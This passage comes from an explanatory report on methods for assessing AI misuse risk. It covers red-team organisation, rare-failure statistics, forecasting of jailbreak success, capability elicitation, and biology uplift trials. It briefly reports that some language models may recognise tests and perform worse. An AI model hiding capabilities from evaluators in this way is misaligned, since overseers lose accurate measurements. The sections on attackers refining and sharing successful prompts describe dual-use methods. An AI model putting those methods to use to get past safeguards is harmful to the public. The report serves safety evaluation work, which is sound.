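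The abstract nevertheless concludes that language models will make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as someone credibly identifies them. An hour of questions can't support that conclusion, though it does support the paper's more modest recommendation that outside experts should test new models before public release. Saving the transcripts and writing down a success criterion would have taken almost no extra work and made the exercise much more useful.

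### Who should do the testing

Goldstein and Sastry compare three ways of organising a red team. The developer can use its own staff, hire outside contractors, or have a third party, such as a government institute, oversee the work and give researchers access.

| Testers | Expertise | Incentives | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | Know the system and the best ways to draw out its abilities; may know little about a particular crime or weapon | May play down risks, or avoid looking for new ones, if they think the company wants to release the product | The company controls what becomes public |
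| Outside contractors | Cover a wider range of subjects | Less exposed to company habits, but the company hires them | Often have to sign nondisclosure agreements |
| Researchers under a third-party overseer | Can come from many fields; the overseer has to be able to judge their skills | Least dependent on the developer, if the overseer is independent and well funded | The overseer can set rules for secrecy and for publishing results |

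Secrecy agreements protect the developer's trade secrets, and there are good reasons not to publish a successful method for making a weapon. But a contractor who finds a serious danger may feel unable to speak up if the company ignores it or misreports the results. Goldstein and Sastry leave open whether the agreements have this effect and recommend research on it. They also cite a proposal to protect good-faith researchers from legal action and losing their accounts. The U.S. AI Safety Institute similarly suggests that developers waive their terms of service and legal liability for red-teamers.

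A third-party overseer could also reduce duplication. A researcher who tests models for three companies currently goes through three vetting processes, but a shared body could vet the researcher once. Goldstein and Sastry compare such a body to the American insurance institute that crash-tests cars. They think it wouldn't have to run every test, since governments could require and conduct a few of the most important ones and leave lower-risk tests to the companies.

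No single group of testers seems sufficient. Company staff are likely to be best at drawing out the model's full capabilities, and outside specialists are more likely to recognise a dangerous answer, but neither group can guarantee that the public will learn the results. For a severe misuse, the best arrangement is probably a mixed team that reports its results to an overseer. However, wider access adds risks, because an approved tester could share that access with others, and any copy of the model that a tester trains to be dangerous needs guarding.

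Developers can also have AI systems do some of the red-teaming. One model writes thousands of prompts, the model under test answers them, and another model or a person looks for harmful answers. This is promising because judging an answer is often easier than producing it, and machines can do tedious work cheaply. Human testers are more likely to notice when an unexpected answer would help a criminal. Automation therefore suits broad searches for known kinds of failure, while specialists can concentrate on unfamiliar ones.

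### What repeated failure is worth

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts and X never does Y. They can't conclude that the success rate is zero, but they can calculate how high it could plausibly be. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and no attempt affects another, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

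(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 failures, the upper limit is about 3/300, or 1%. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of 0.1%, at which 300 attempts would miss the behaviour about 74% of the time (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74).

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of missing a behaviour with a rate of 0.1% |
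|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 97% |
| 300 | about 1% | 74% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 5% |

If a system gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of requests of a certain kind, testers who make 3,000 attempts have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Whether that rate matters depends on how often people will make such requests. A million requests would produce about 1,000 harmful answers.

Some common statistical methods understate this uncertainty. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company's safety report on a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for users, gives confidence intervals calculated by resampling the model's own attempts. It warns that these can be too narrow when a success rate is near zero and there are few attempts. If every attempt failed, every resample also contains only failures, and the interval shrinks to exactly 0%. The rule of three avoids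 this by setting the upper 95% confidence limit at about three divided by the number of attempts.

But the rule assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble those that real users will make. The attempts are not independent if testers try 300 slight variations of one idea. If the idea is bad, the testers learn little more from all 300 than they would from a few.

Real attackers violate both assumptions because they learn from their attempts. They revise prompts that nearly work, and they reuse and share prompts that do. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 works every time and the others never do. Testers who try 300 prompts at random will miss it about 74% of the time, just as before. But once someone finds it and posts it online, everyone who copies it will succeed on the first attempt, even though the average success rate over all possible prompts is still 0.1%.

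### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A developer may be able to test a few thousand prompts before releasing a model that will answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, presents a way to use such a small test to estimate how the model will behave at that larger scale. A prompt that the model nearly always refuses may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer, which the paper calls the prompt's elicitation probability. Measuring this probability lets researchers learn even from prompts that produced no harmful answer in testing, because it distinguishes a prompt that works once in 10,000 attempts from one that works once in 100 million.

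They found that the highest elicitation probability in a sample tends to rise in a regular way as the sample grows. The table uses invented numbers that fit this pattern.

| Prompts in the sample | Chance that the best prompt works | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

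Here the number of zeros in the odds halves each time the sample grows tenfold. More generally, the score −log(−log p) rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In the invented example, a developer who asked each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no harmful answer, but 100,000 prompts would probably include one that draws a harmful answer about a tenth of the time.

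To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 prompts asking for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these prompts and checked them against larger ones. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, the figure was 72%. Underestimates give developers false reassurance, and the method produced them in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

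Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated directly from the model's probabilities for each successive word. But a model can give the same dangerous information in many other sentences, so the researchers also ran a smaller test in which they sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and looked for a key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the best prompt would work more than half the time.

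They also calculated the chance of at least one harmful answer when many prompts each have a small chance of producing one. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the elicitation probabilities, that chance is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If an attacker tries 10,000 prompts that each have an independent 0.03% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 95%. A persistent attacker may therefore succeed even if no single prompt is reliable.

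The method corrects well for a difference in scale, within limits. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the tests, and forecasts for a popular chatbot may require extrapolating much further. The method doesn't account for attackers who learn, because Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. They acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model, and suggest updating the forecasts after release with the prompts people actually send.

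Red-teamers can also use the forecasts to plan their work. Jones and colleagues considered a tester with a fixed budget who could buy many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from a better one. Following the forecasts led to the better choice 63% of the time, a modest gain over the 54% from always choosing the option that won more often. Most of that gain comes from cases where a wrong choice would matter most. When the two options' highest elicitation probabilities differed more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

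### The elicitation problem

Even a very large number of failures may show only that the testers used the model badly. Elicitation means drawing out what a system can do, by prompting, tools or further training. It is hard to know whether testers have done enough of it, which Goldstein and Sastry call the capability elicitation problem. They cite a study in which adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's performance. Nobody could have predicted this from the model's design, and there may always be another phrase, tool or training method that nobody has tried.

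Elicitation methods can greatly affect a model's test results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites a case in which researchers improved a model's performance on a cybersecurity test by up to 20 times by letting it use tools and reason in steps, among other techniques. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites work by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR found that on some tasks where models act as agents, the elicitation method affected the results much more than the model version did. The audit concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about one test set-up unless it includes the elicitation methods.

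The most convincing negative results come from testers who have tried to train the model to do the task, or something close to it. If the model still fails, the ordinary version is unlikely to be able to do the task. Testers can also remove the model's refusal training, so that they don't mistake a refusal for inability. Both techniques require more access than an ordinary customer has. An outside group that can only type questions into a chatbot should therefore report a failure more cautiously than a developer that has retrained the model.

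Testers have no agreed point at which to stop testing. Shah and colleagues consider a rule that testers should put in more effort than a threat actor would, but think this is probably too conservative and leave the question open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, quotes one developer's rule that testers should extrapolate from their own resources to those of the relevant threat actors. The reviewers gave the developer 75% on this criterion, but wanted to know what resources it assumed those actors to have. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether a week of testing matches what a lone fraudster could do or falls far short of what an intelligence service could do.

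Some language models can apparently recognise when they are being tested, a problem that *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) addresses. If a model performs worse when it recognises a test, testers will underestimate what it can do elsewhere. Making tests resemble ordinary use may help, as may further training, which may bring out an ability the model had been withholding. Neither method gives certainty, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a particular harmful capability.

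### When a misuse is plausible enough

Even when assessors can't prove that a system is incapable of a misuse, they have to decide how to treat one that falls short of carrying it out in full. Goldstein and Sastry don't require a demonstration of the complete misuse to consider it plausible. If a model can design new harmless chemicals, for example, it may be plausible that it could design harmful ones. They acknowledge that no standard threshold exists for "plausible enough" and that assessors have to use judgement.

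A safety margin makes this judgement easier to check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on a computer network has ten steps and X completes seven in a simulation. If better tools and further training added as many as three steps for earlier models, the assessor should treat the whole attack as plausible. If X completed only four steps, there would be more room, but a gain as large as the one in the cybersecurity test would still exceed the margin. Past improvements can therefore help set the margin, but they cannot guarantee that it is large enough.

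Developers also need a margin because they can't run every test continuously, and a model in training may pass a dangerous threshold between two tests. Shah and colleagues describe developers setting a lower warning level to leave enough time to prepare safeguards. Some developers measure this gap in months and others in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it.

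As a precaution, OpenAI decided in July 2025 to treat ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, and turned on the corresponding safeguards. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model has High capability if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this. It had tested a version without the usual refusals and tried several elicitation methods, but still described the results as a lower bound on what the model might do. OpenAI later made the same decision about the reasoning version of GPT-5.

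OpenAI applied the High designation as a precaution, saying it lacked definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. Fortune (2025) reported that the classification meant the model could provide meaningful assistance to novices, which is what the threshold describes. Precautionary designations are easy to misread as findings in this way, so anyone using one in an assessment should record it as a decision made under uncertainty and look separately for the test results.

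On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability, the one above High. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from only a general goal. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

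Taken literally, "cannot rule out" could apply to almost any capable model because of the elicitation problem, so a company that acted on the phrase alone would have to restrict nearly all of them. OpenAI had a more specific reason for precaution, because Astra had performed strongly in preliminary tests. Acting on those results was sensible, since a delay of a few weeks does much less harm than releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. However, strict safeguards can also block people who are trying to repair the flaws.

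Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

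These successes are much stronger evidence of plausibility than the MIT exercise, because Astra did technical work on real software and the testers could check that the attacks worked. However, the results are OpenAI's own, and the company obtained the benchmark scores with special access for security work, so the scores don't show what an ordinary customer could get from the default version.

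## Performance: how well does it do it?

A plausibility test can stop at the first success, but at the performance stage the assessor measures how often the system succeeds, how good the results are, and how much time, money and skill they take. For the hospital phishing question, this means counting the passwords obtained rather than judging a single email.

The main methods, in rising order of realism and cost, are fixed question sets, simulated tasks, controlled experiments with people, and field experiments. Biology is a good subject for comparing them because researchers there have tried all but the last. Some of the cheaper methods have suggested much more uplift than the controlled experiments found.

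### Fixed question sets

Researchers usually call a fixed question set a benchmark. Specialists write the questions and scoring rules, other specialists answer the questions to provide a human comparison, and the assessor gives each model the same questions. This method costs little, and other groups can repeat it exactly.

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories. To get a question right, the model has to pick out every correct statement from a list. Experts average about 22%. Anthropic reports scores of 57% for Claude Mythos Preview and 48% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 in the Mythos Preview system card, a safety report published in April 2026.

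These scores measure what a model knows when an expert has worded the question. They can be too high if the model saw the answers during training. Goldstein and Sastry also mention models that exploit accidental clues, such as the correct option being the longest, and developers who tune a model to do well on a particular benchmark. Keeping the questions private helps with all three problems, but then outsiders can't check the quality of the questions.

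Benchmarks can also become saturated, which means that models score too well for the benchmark to separate more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. Anthropic dropped several tests from the Mythos Preview card because Claude Opus 4.5 had already saturated them. Models can still improve on the virology test, but Anthropic's threshold for a notable result is the experts' average. Its recent models score more than twice that, so crossing the threshold provides no new information about the latest model.

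Small differences in score between models mean little, because a change in the testing software can reverse them. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports results from the same virology test with updated software. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, although neither model had changed.

### Simulated tasks

In a simulated task, the model carries out a multi-step job on a computer, often with tools, and the assessor scores the result. In computer security, one such task is the cyber range, a practice network that the model tries to break into. In biology, Anthropic uses two "long-form virology tasks", developed with outside organisations, in which the model plans the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. A score above 0.80 on these tasks counts as notable.

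The scoring can go wrong even if the task is realistic. On one of the two tasks, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77, compared with 0.82 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.7. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that often left out small steps the rubric gave points for, rather than to reduced capability. This is plausible, but a rubric that penalises short answers presumably also rewards long ones. Assessors should therefore read high-scoring answers as carefully as those with disappointing scores.

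A simulated task can also be a weak proxy for the harm. Anthropic uses one task to test whether a model can design DNA that gets past the checks run by companies that make DNA to order. The scorer may reject some approaches that would work and accept others that would not produce a functioning virus. In the September card, Anthropic says it plans to retire the test because it increasingly doubts that the results show whether the designs would work in a living system.

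Another of its tests avoids some of these problems. The gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished measurements of RNA sequences, and the model has to predict how other sequences will perform and then design better ones. The answers can't have been in the training data, and the predictions can be checked against real measurements. Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for this work, and Mythos Preview's predictions beat the 90th percentile of that group. Anthropic describes this ability as necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences.

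Even this comparison depends on each side's resources. The human participants had two to three hours, while the models had two hours of tool use and up to a million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). An outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, estimates from wages and token prices that the people had 2 to 10 times as many resources as the models. If so, the result may understate what the model can do with a larger budget.

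### Experiments with written tasks

Question sets and simulated tasks don't measure how well a threat actor can use the AI system. A novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. To find out what a person gains from the system, the assessor recruits people who resemble the threat actor and randomly divides them into two groups. One group has the usual resources, such as a search engine, and the other has the AI system as well. Both get the same task and the same time limit, and the graders shouldn't know which group produced which answer.

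Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose making such experiments a standard part of safety testing. They call the quantity of interest "harmful capability uplift" and define it as a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

A ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference, and 2 means it doubled performance. They also recommend a third condition in which the AI works alone. If the AI does as well alone as with a person, the person may just be passing on its answers.

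Survey experiments follow the same logic but measure how an audience responds. Goldstein and Sastry cite one in which participants were worse at recognising false tweets written by the language model GPT-3 than those written by people. This design suits misuses aimed at the public, whereas in biology the person to study is usually the one using the AI.

A 2024 red-team study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest for RAND, an American research institute, had a comparison group, unlike the MIT classroom exercise. Fifteen teams, four to six per condition, planned biological attacks and received scores for the viability of their plans. The teams with AI scored slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the models are long out of date. The table gives results for it and several later trials, taken from a review by Vaccaro and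 colleagues.

| Trial | Written task | Ratio U |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Plan a biological attack | 0.94 (not significant) |
| OpenAI, 100 participants | Research for creating a biological threat | 1.15 (not significant) |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 card | Draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon | 2.1 (significant) |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 card | The same kind of plan | Opus 4: 2.5 (significant); Sonnet 4: 1.7; Sonnet 3.7: 1.5 (neither significant) |
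| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 card | Plan the reconstruction of a virus | Opus 4.5: 1.97; Opus 4: 1.82; Sonnet 3.7: 1.32 |

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic's trial of acquisition plans compared two groups of 8 to 10 people, who worked for up to two days. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute, an advocacy group, listed no such trial for six other developers, although the review by Vaccaro and colleagues includes trials by OpenAI and Meta.

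Small groups give unstable results. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 2.1 in one trial of acquisition plans and 1.5 in the next, and only the higher figure was significant. The model was the same, so the change must have come from the participants, the grading, the conditions or chance. The ratios also compare rubric scores, and a plan with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as likely to work, because one fatal mistake can ruin an otherwise excellent plan.

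In a later trial for the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise spend up to 16 hours writing a complete laboratory protocol for producing a virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 kinds of mistake that would guarantee failure. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 such mistakes per protocol would be notable.

| Group | Size | Average number of fatal mistakes |
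|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six with only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two fatal mistakes. Mythos Preview alone did about as well as the biologists who used it, so they may have added little. Those with Opus 4.6 did worse than those with the older Opus 4.5. This might be chance, or it might be because they had three days instead of four to complete their 16 hours.

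More recently, Anthropic has compared specialists with generalists. Biologists worked with experts in language models to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Anthropic reports in the June card that two of the three generalist teams using Claude Mythos 5 beat all three specialist teams. In the September exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, though graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Anthropic concludes that the models largely close the gap in expertise.

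This may be right, but each exercise had only five or six teams, and all of them used the model, so the results don't show how much either kind of team gained from it. The June graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, compared with 16 hours with it. Their estimate is informed, but nobody measured how long the work takes without AI.

The outside review agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably can't replace the world's leading weapons specialists. However, it objects that this conclusion depends heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons. It also criticises Anthropic for reporting no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. Anthropic's September card says the company may skip expensive work such as uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. This is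 a reasonable way to save money, but a series of small advances could then go a long time without a proper trial.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result from written tasks. The study gave 57 biology novices difficult problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, and others also had leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. On the virology test described earlier, novices scored 5% without the models and 28% with them, compared with 22% for experts.

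Overall, Zhang and colleagues report that the models made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities. Novices' chance of a right answer rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. That is still a large effect, but multiplying 5% by 4.16 would overstate their accuracy with the models as almost 21%.

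The comparison with experts is less reliable. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and some of the novices had experience in evaluating language models or writing prompts for them. A few participants also found questions from two public benchmarks online, so the researchers stopped collecting data early for one of those benchmarks. On many benchmarks, the best model working alone did better than the novices using models, which suggests that the novices could have got more out of the models.

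Novices showed no uplift on one benchmark, a long virology task, scoring 0.58 without the models and 0.53 with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave both groups the key scientific paper. If finding the right source is the hardest part of a task, giving everyone that source removes most of what the AI could contribute.

### A trial in a real laboratory

A good written answer may be of little use to someone who has never handled living cells. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an early test of this. People with no laboratory experience attempted a complex procedure with either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. The study was too small to give a significant result, but watching the participants helped the researchers identify points where controls might limit misuse without hindering legitimate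 work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a much larger trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers turned off (77 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

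The participants attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small amounts of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The researchers used a stand-in virus of a type common in gene therapy. They gave the participants goals and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

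The researchers' main measure, registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models therefore produced no measurable benefit on the main outcome.

The other results were somewhat more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a larger and statistically significant difference. However, excluding people who dropped out or missed sessions can make the groups less comparable, and testing several tasks increases the chance that one result will look significant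 by accident.

The group with models also got further through the work. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 smaller steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of this group completed the step. The models seem to have helped people get started, which a count of finished tasks would not show.

The participants' records suggest why the benefit was small. Models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image to one.

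Zhang and colleagues had found a large effect with many of the same models. The difference between the two studies is good evidence that written problems are an imperfect proxy for laboratory work. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking proxies systematically by measuring uplift on pairs of similar tasks and seeing how well one result predicts the other. They would accept a proxy that explains just over a quarter of the variation in results, which is a low threshold.

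The laboratory trial was also a proxy for real misuse. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate steps into one project. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. They could work on the tasks only during the sessions, and none was trying to hurt anyone. A determined attacker might persist longer but would also face obstacles that the researchers had removed.

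### What the trial could have detected

The trial was too small for its result of 5.2% against 6.6% to prove that language models don't help. The P value for the main result was 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time. It is not the probability that the models made no difference.

Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant effect if an effect of a given size exists. For two equal groups, with 80% power and the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

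n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. If p₁ is 6.6% and p₂ is 22%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.233 ÷ 0.0237, or about 77 people per group. The trial's groups were almost exactly this size, so it could reliably detect a success rate that more than tripled, from 6.6% to roughly 22%. The one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used could detect a slightly smaller rise.

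| Success rate with AI, if it is 6.6% without | Ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2% | 1.4 | about 1,600 |
| 13.2% | 2 | about 320 |
| 22% | 3.3 | about 77 |
| 33% | 5 | about 32 |

Hong and colleagues planned for adequate statistical power. They expected success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, and a separate panel of experts and superforecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder than expected. Given the internet group's actual success rate, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

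In the trial, the success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the baseline.

An equivalence test is a better way to support a claim of safety. The assessor decides in advance how much uplift would be too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this test when a result is not statistically significant. They also want trials to have 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

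Their example of such an effect is a ratio of 5. By that standard the laboratory trial was large enough, and its interval rules out a fivefold increase. But a threshold of 5 seems too high for catastrophic misuse. If 1,000 people a year tried to make a biological weapon and 1% succeeded, doubling the success rate would mean ten more successes a year. The threshold should depend on the severity of the harm and the number of people likely to attempt it.

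The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it can mislead when the rate without AI is high or very low. In the cell-growing task, 55.3% of people succeeded without AI, so even a perfect result with AI would give a ratio of only 1.8. When success is rare, the ratio can be inflated by chance. Vaccaro and colleagues treat a ratio with zero in the denominator as infinite and as a sign that the AI has made something newly possible. But if the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, a group of ten people working without it has about a 50% chance of having no successes. If that happens, a single success in the AI group would produce an infinite ratio, mostly by luck. Reporting the raw counts beside the ratio makes this easy to spot.

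After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. The model lets the effect differ between tasks but assumes that each task provides some information about the others. It estimates that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

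This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but it depends on that assumption. The model gives a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, compared with 0.79 in the raw data. The increase comes from more favourable results on other tasks, especially growing cells. If AI helps with some tasks and not with others, combining them will make it look more useful than it is for the hardest part of the work. The analysis was also post hoc, chosen after the researchers saw how few people had finished. It is a reason to run a larger trial, but a poor basis for claiming that uplift does or doesn't exist.

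### From mid-2025 models to 2026 models

Most of the models in the laboratory trial were available when it began in June 2025. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended. Later models do better on several written tests, including Anthropic's count of fatal mistakes in virus protocols. A better model might also avoid some of the mistakes seen in the trial, such as wrong DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues point to newer systems designed for biology and caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

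Users may also improve. The participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and people with more practice, or with software that guides them through the work, might get more from the same model. But better instructions from a newer model don't improve a user's manual skill. How much newer models help will depend on whether a lack of information or a lack of manual skill was the greater obstacle, and the trial doesn't separate the two cleanly.

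There appears to be no published laboratory trial with novices using 2026 models. It would be wrong to assume that the effect is still 1.4, and equally wrong to scale it up in line with benchmark scores. Vaccaro and colleagues propose something more careful than either, which is to forecast uplift from several benchmarks at once:

U ≈ β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + …

Researchers would estimate the weights (β₁, β₂ and so on) from past trials and use the formula to decide when a new trial is necessary. This could save a lot of money, because a benchmark takes far less time than an eight-week trial. But there are currently too few comparable trials to estimate the weights well. Repeating one good trial design with successive models would help more than running a dozen more trials, each with a different task.

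### Field experiments

A field experiment tests X in the setting where the misuse would occur, usually on people who don't know about the test. The results reflect conditions that are hard to recreate in a laboratory, such as busy readers or existing spam filters.

Kreps and Kriner (2023) tested whether someone could use a language model to give politicians a false picture of what voters think. They sent letters, some written by people and some by AI, to 7,132 US state legislators and measured how often the offices replied and at what length. According to Goldstein and Sastry, the legislators replied to the AI letters only a few per cent less often than to the human ones.

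The experiment is strong evidence that AI letters could pass as ordinary mail in real offices. A laboratory study with volunteers posing as legislators would have been much less convincing. But a reply doesn't show that the letter changed the legislator's opinion, let alone a vote. An actual campaign might also send hundreds of letters to the same office, where staff could notice the similarities. The AI letters did slightly worse than the human ones, so any advantage to a bad actor would have to come from lower cost or greater scale.

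Field experiments create ethical problems that benchmarks don't. Asking the legislators for permission would have told them what to look for, and answering invented voters takes time away from real ones. The hospital phishing test is easier to justify because it would be part of ordinary staff training.

Researchers often could not justify running the most informative experiment. Goldstein and Sastry note that to learn directly how the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation, would use a new AI system, researchers would have to give it the system. Researchers also cannot release an AI-designed pathogen to see whether it works. For biological weapons, a laboratory trial with a harmless virus is therefore about as realistic as an experiment can be, and its results still have to be extrapolated to people with different motives and fewer resources. Goldstein and Sastry suggest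 that data on real misuse might eventually help by showing which test results best predict what happens outside the laboratory.

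## Marginal utility: would a bad actor gain by using it?

An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with an AI system. A threat actor deciding whether to use the system also has to consider its price, the effort of learning it, the risk of getting caught and the other tools available. Marginal utility is what the actor gains by using the system instead of the best alternative, after accounting for price, effort and risk. If that gain is close to zero, the actor has little reason to switch, even if the system scores well in tests.

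### Why a high score may not lead to adoption

Improving one step of a crime helps little if another step limits the operation. The fraudster in the hospital example needs a list of addresses, a fake page, a web domain to host it, emails that get past the filters, and a way to use or sell the passwords. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign costs $1,000, including $100 for writing the emails. If X makes the writing free, the campaign still costs $900, so the saving is at most 10%, however good the emails are.

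Researchers can look for the limiting steps before they design any tests. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that did this for computer attacks, using more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI. Experts identified the "bottlenecks", steps that took at least 10% of an attack's total resources, and the researchers then measured how much AI reduced the resources each one required.

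Research on "adversarial examples" shows what can happen without such a check. These are inputs, such as images, with small calculated changes that make an AI system misclassify them. The best-known paper on them had more than 18,000 citations, but *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, by Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda of Cisco Systems, reports a striking lack of documented cases in which criminals had used the technique to do harm. People who wanted to fool a camera generally did something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

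### Choosing the comparison

Depending on the threat actor, the baseline may be software, one expert or a whole team.

| Compare X with | When to use this comparison | In the phishing example |
|---|---|---|
| Existing software | The actor already has tools for the task | Email templates and translation software |
| One expert | The actor lacks one skill and could pay for it | A fluent writer of English |
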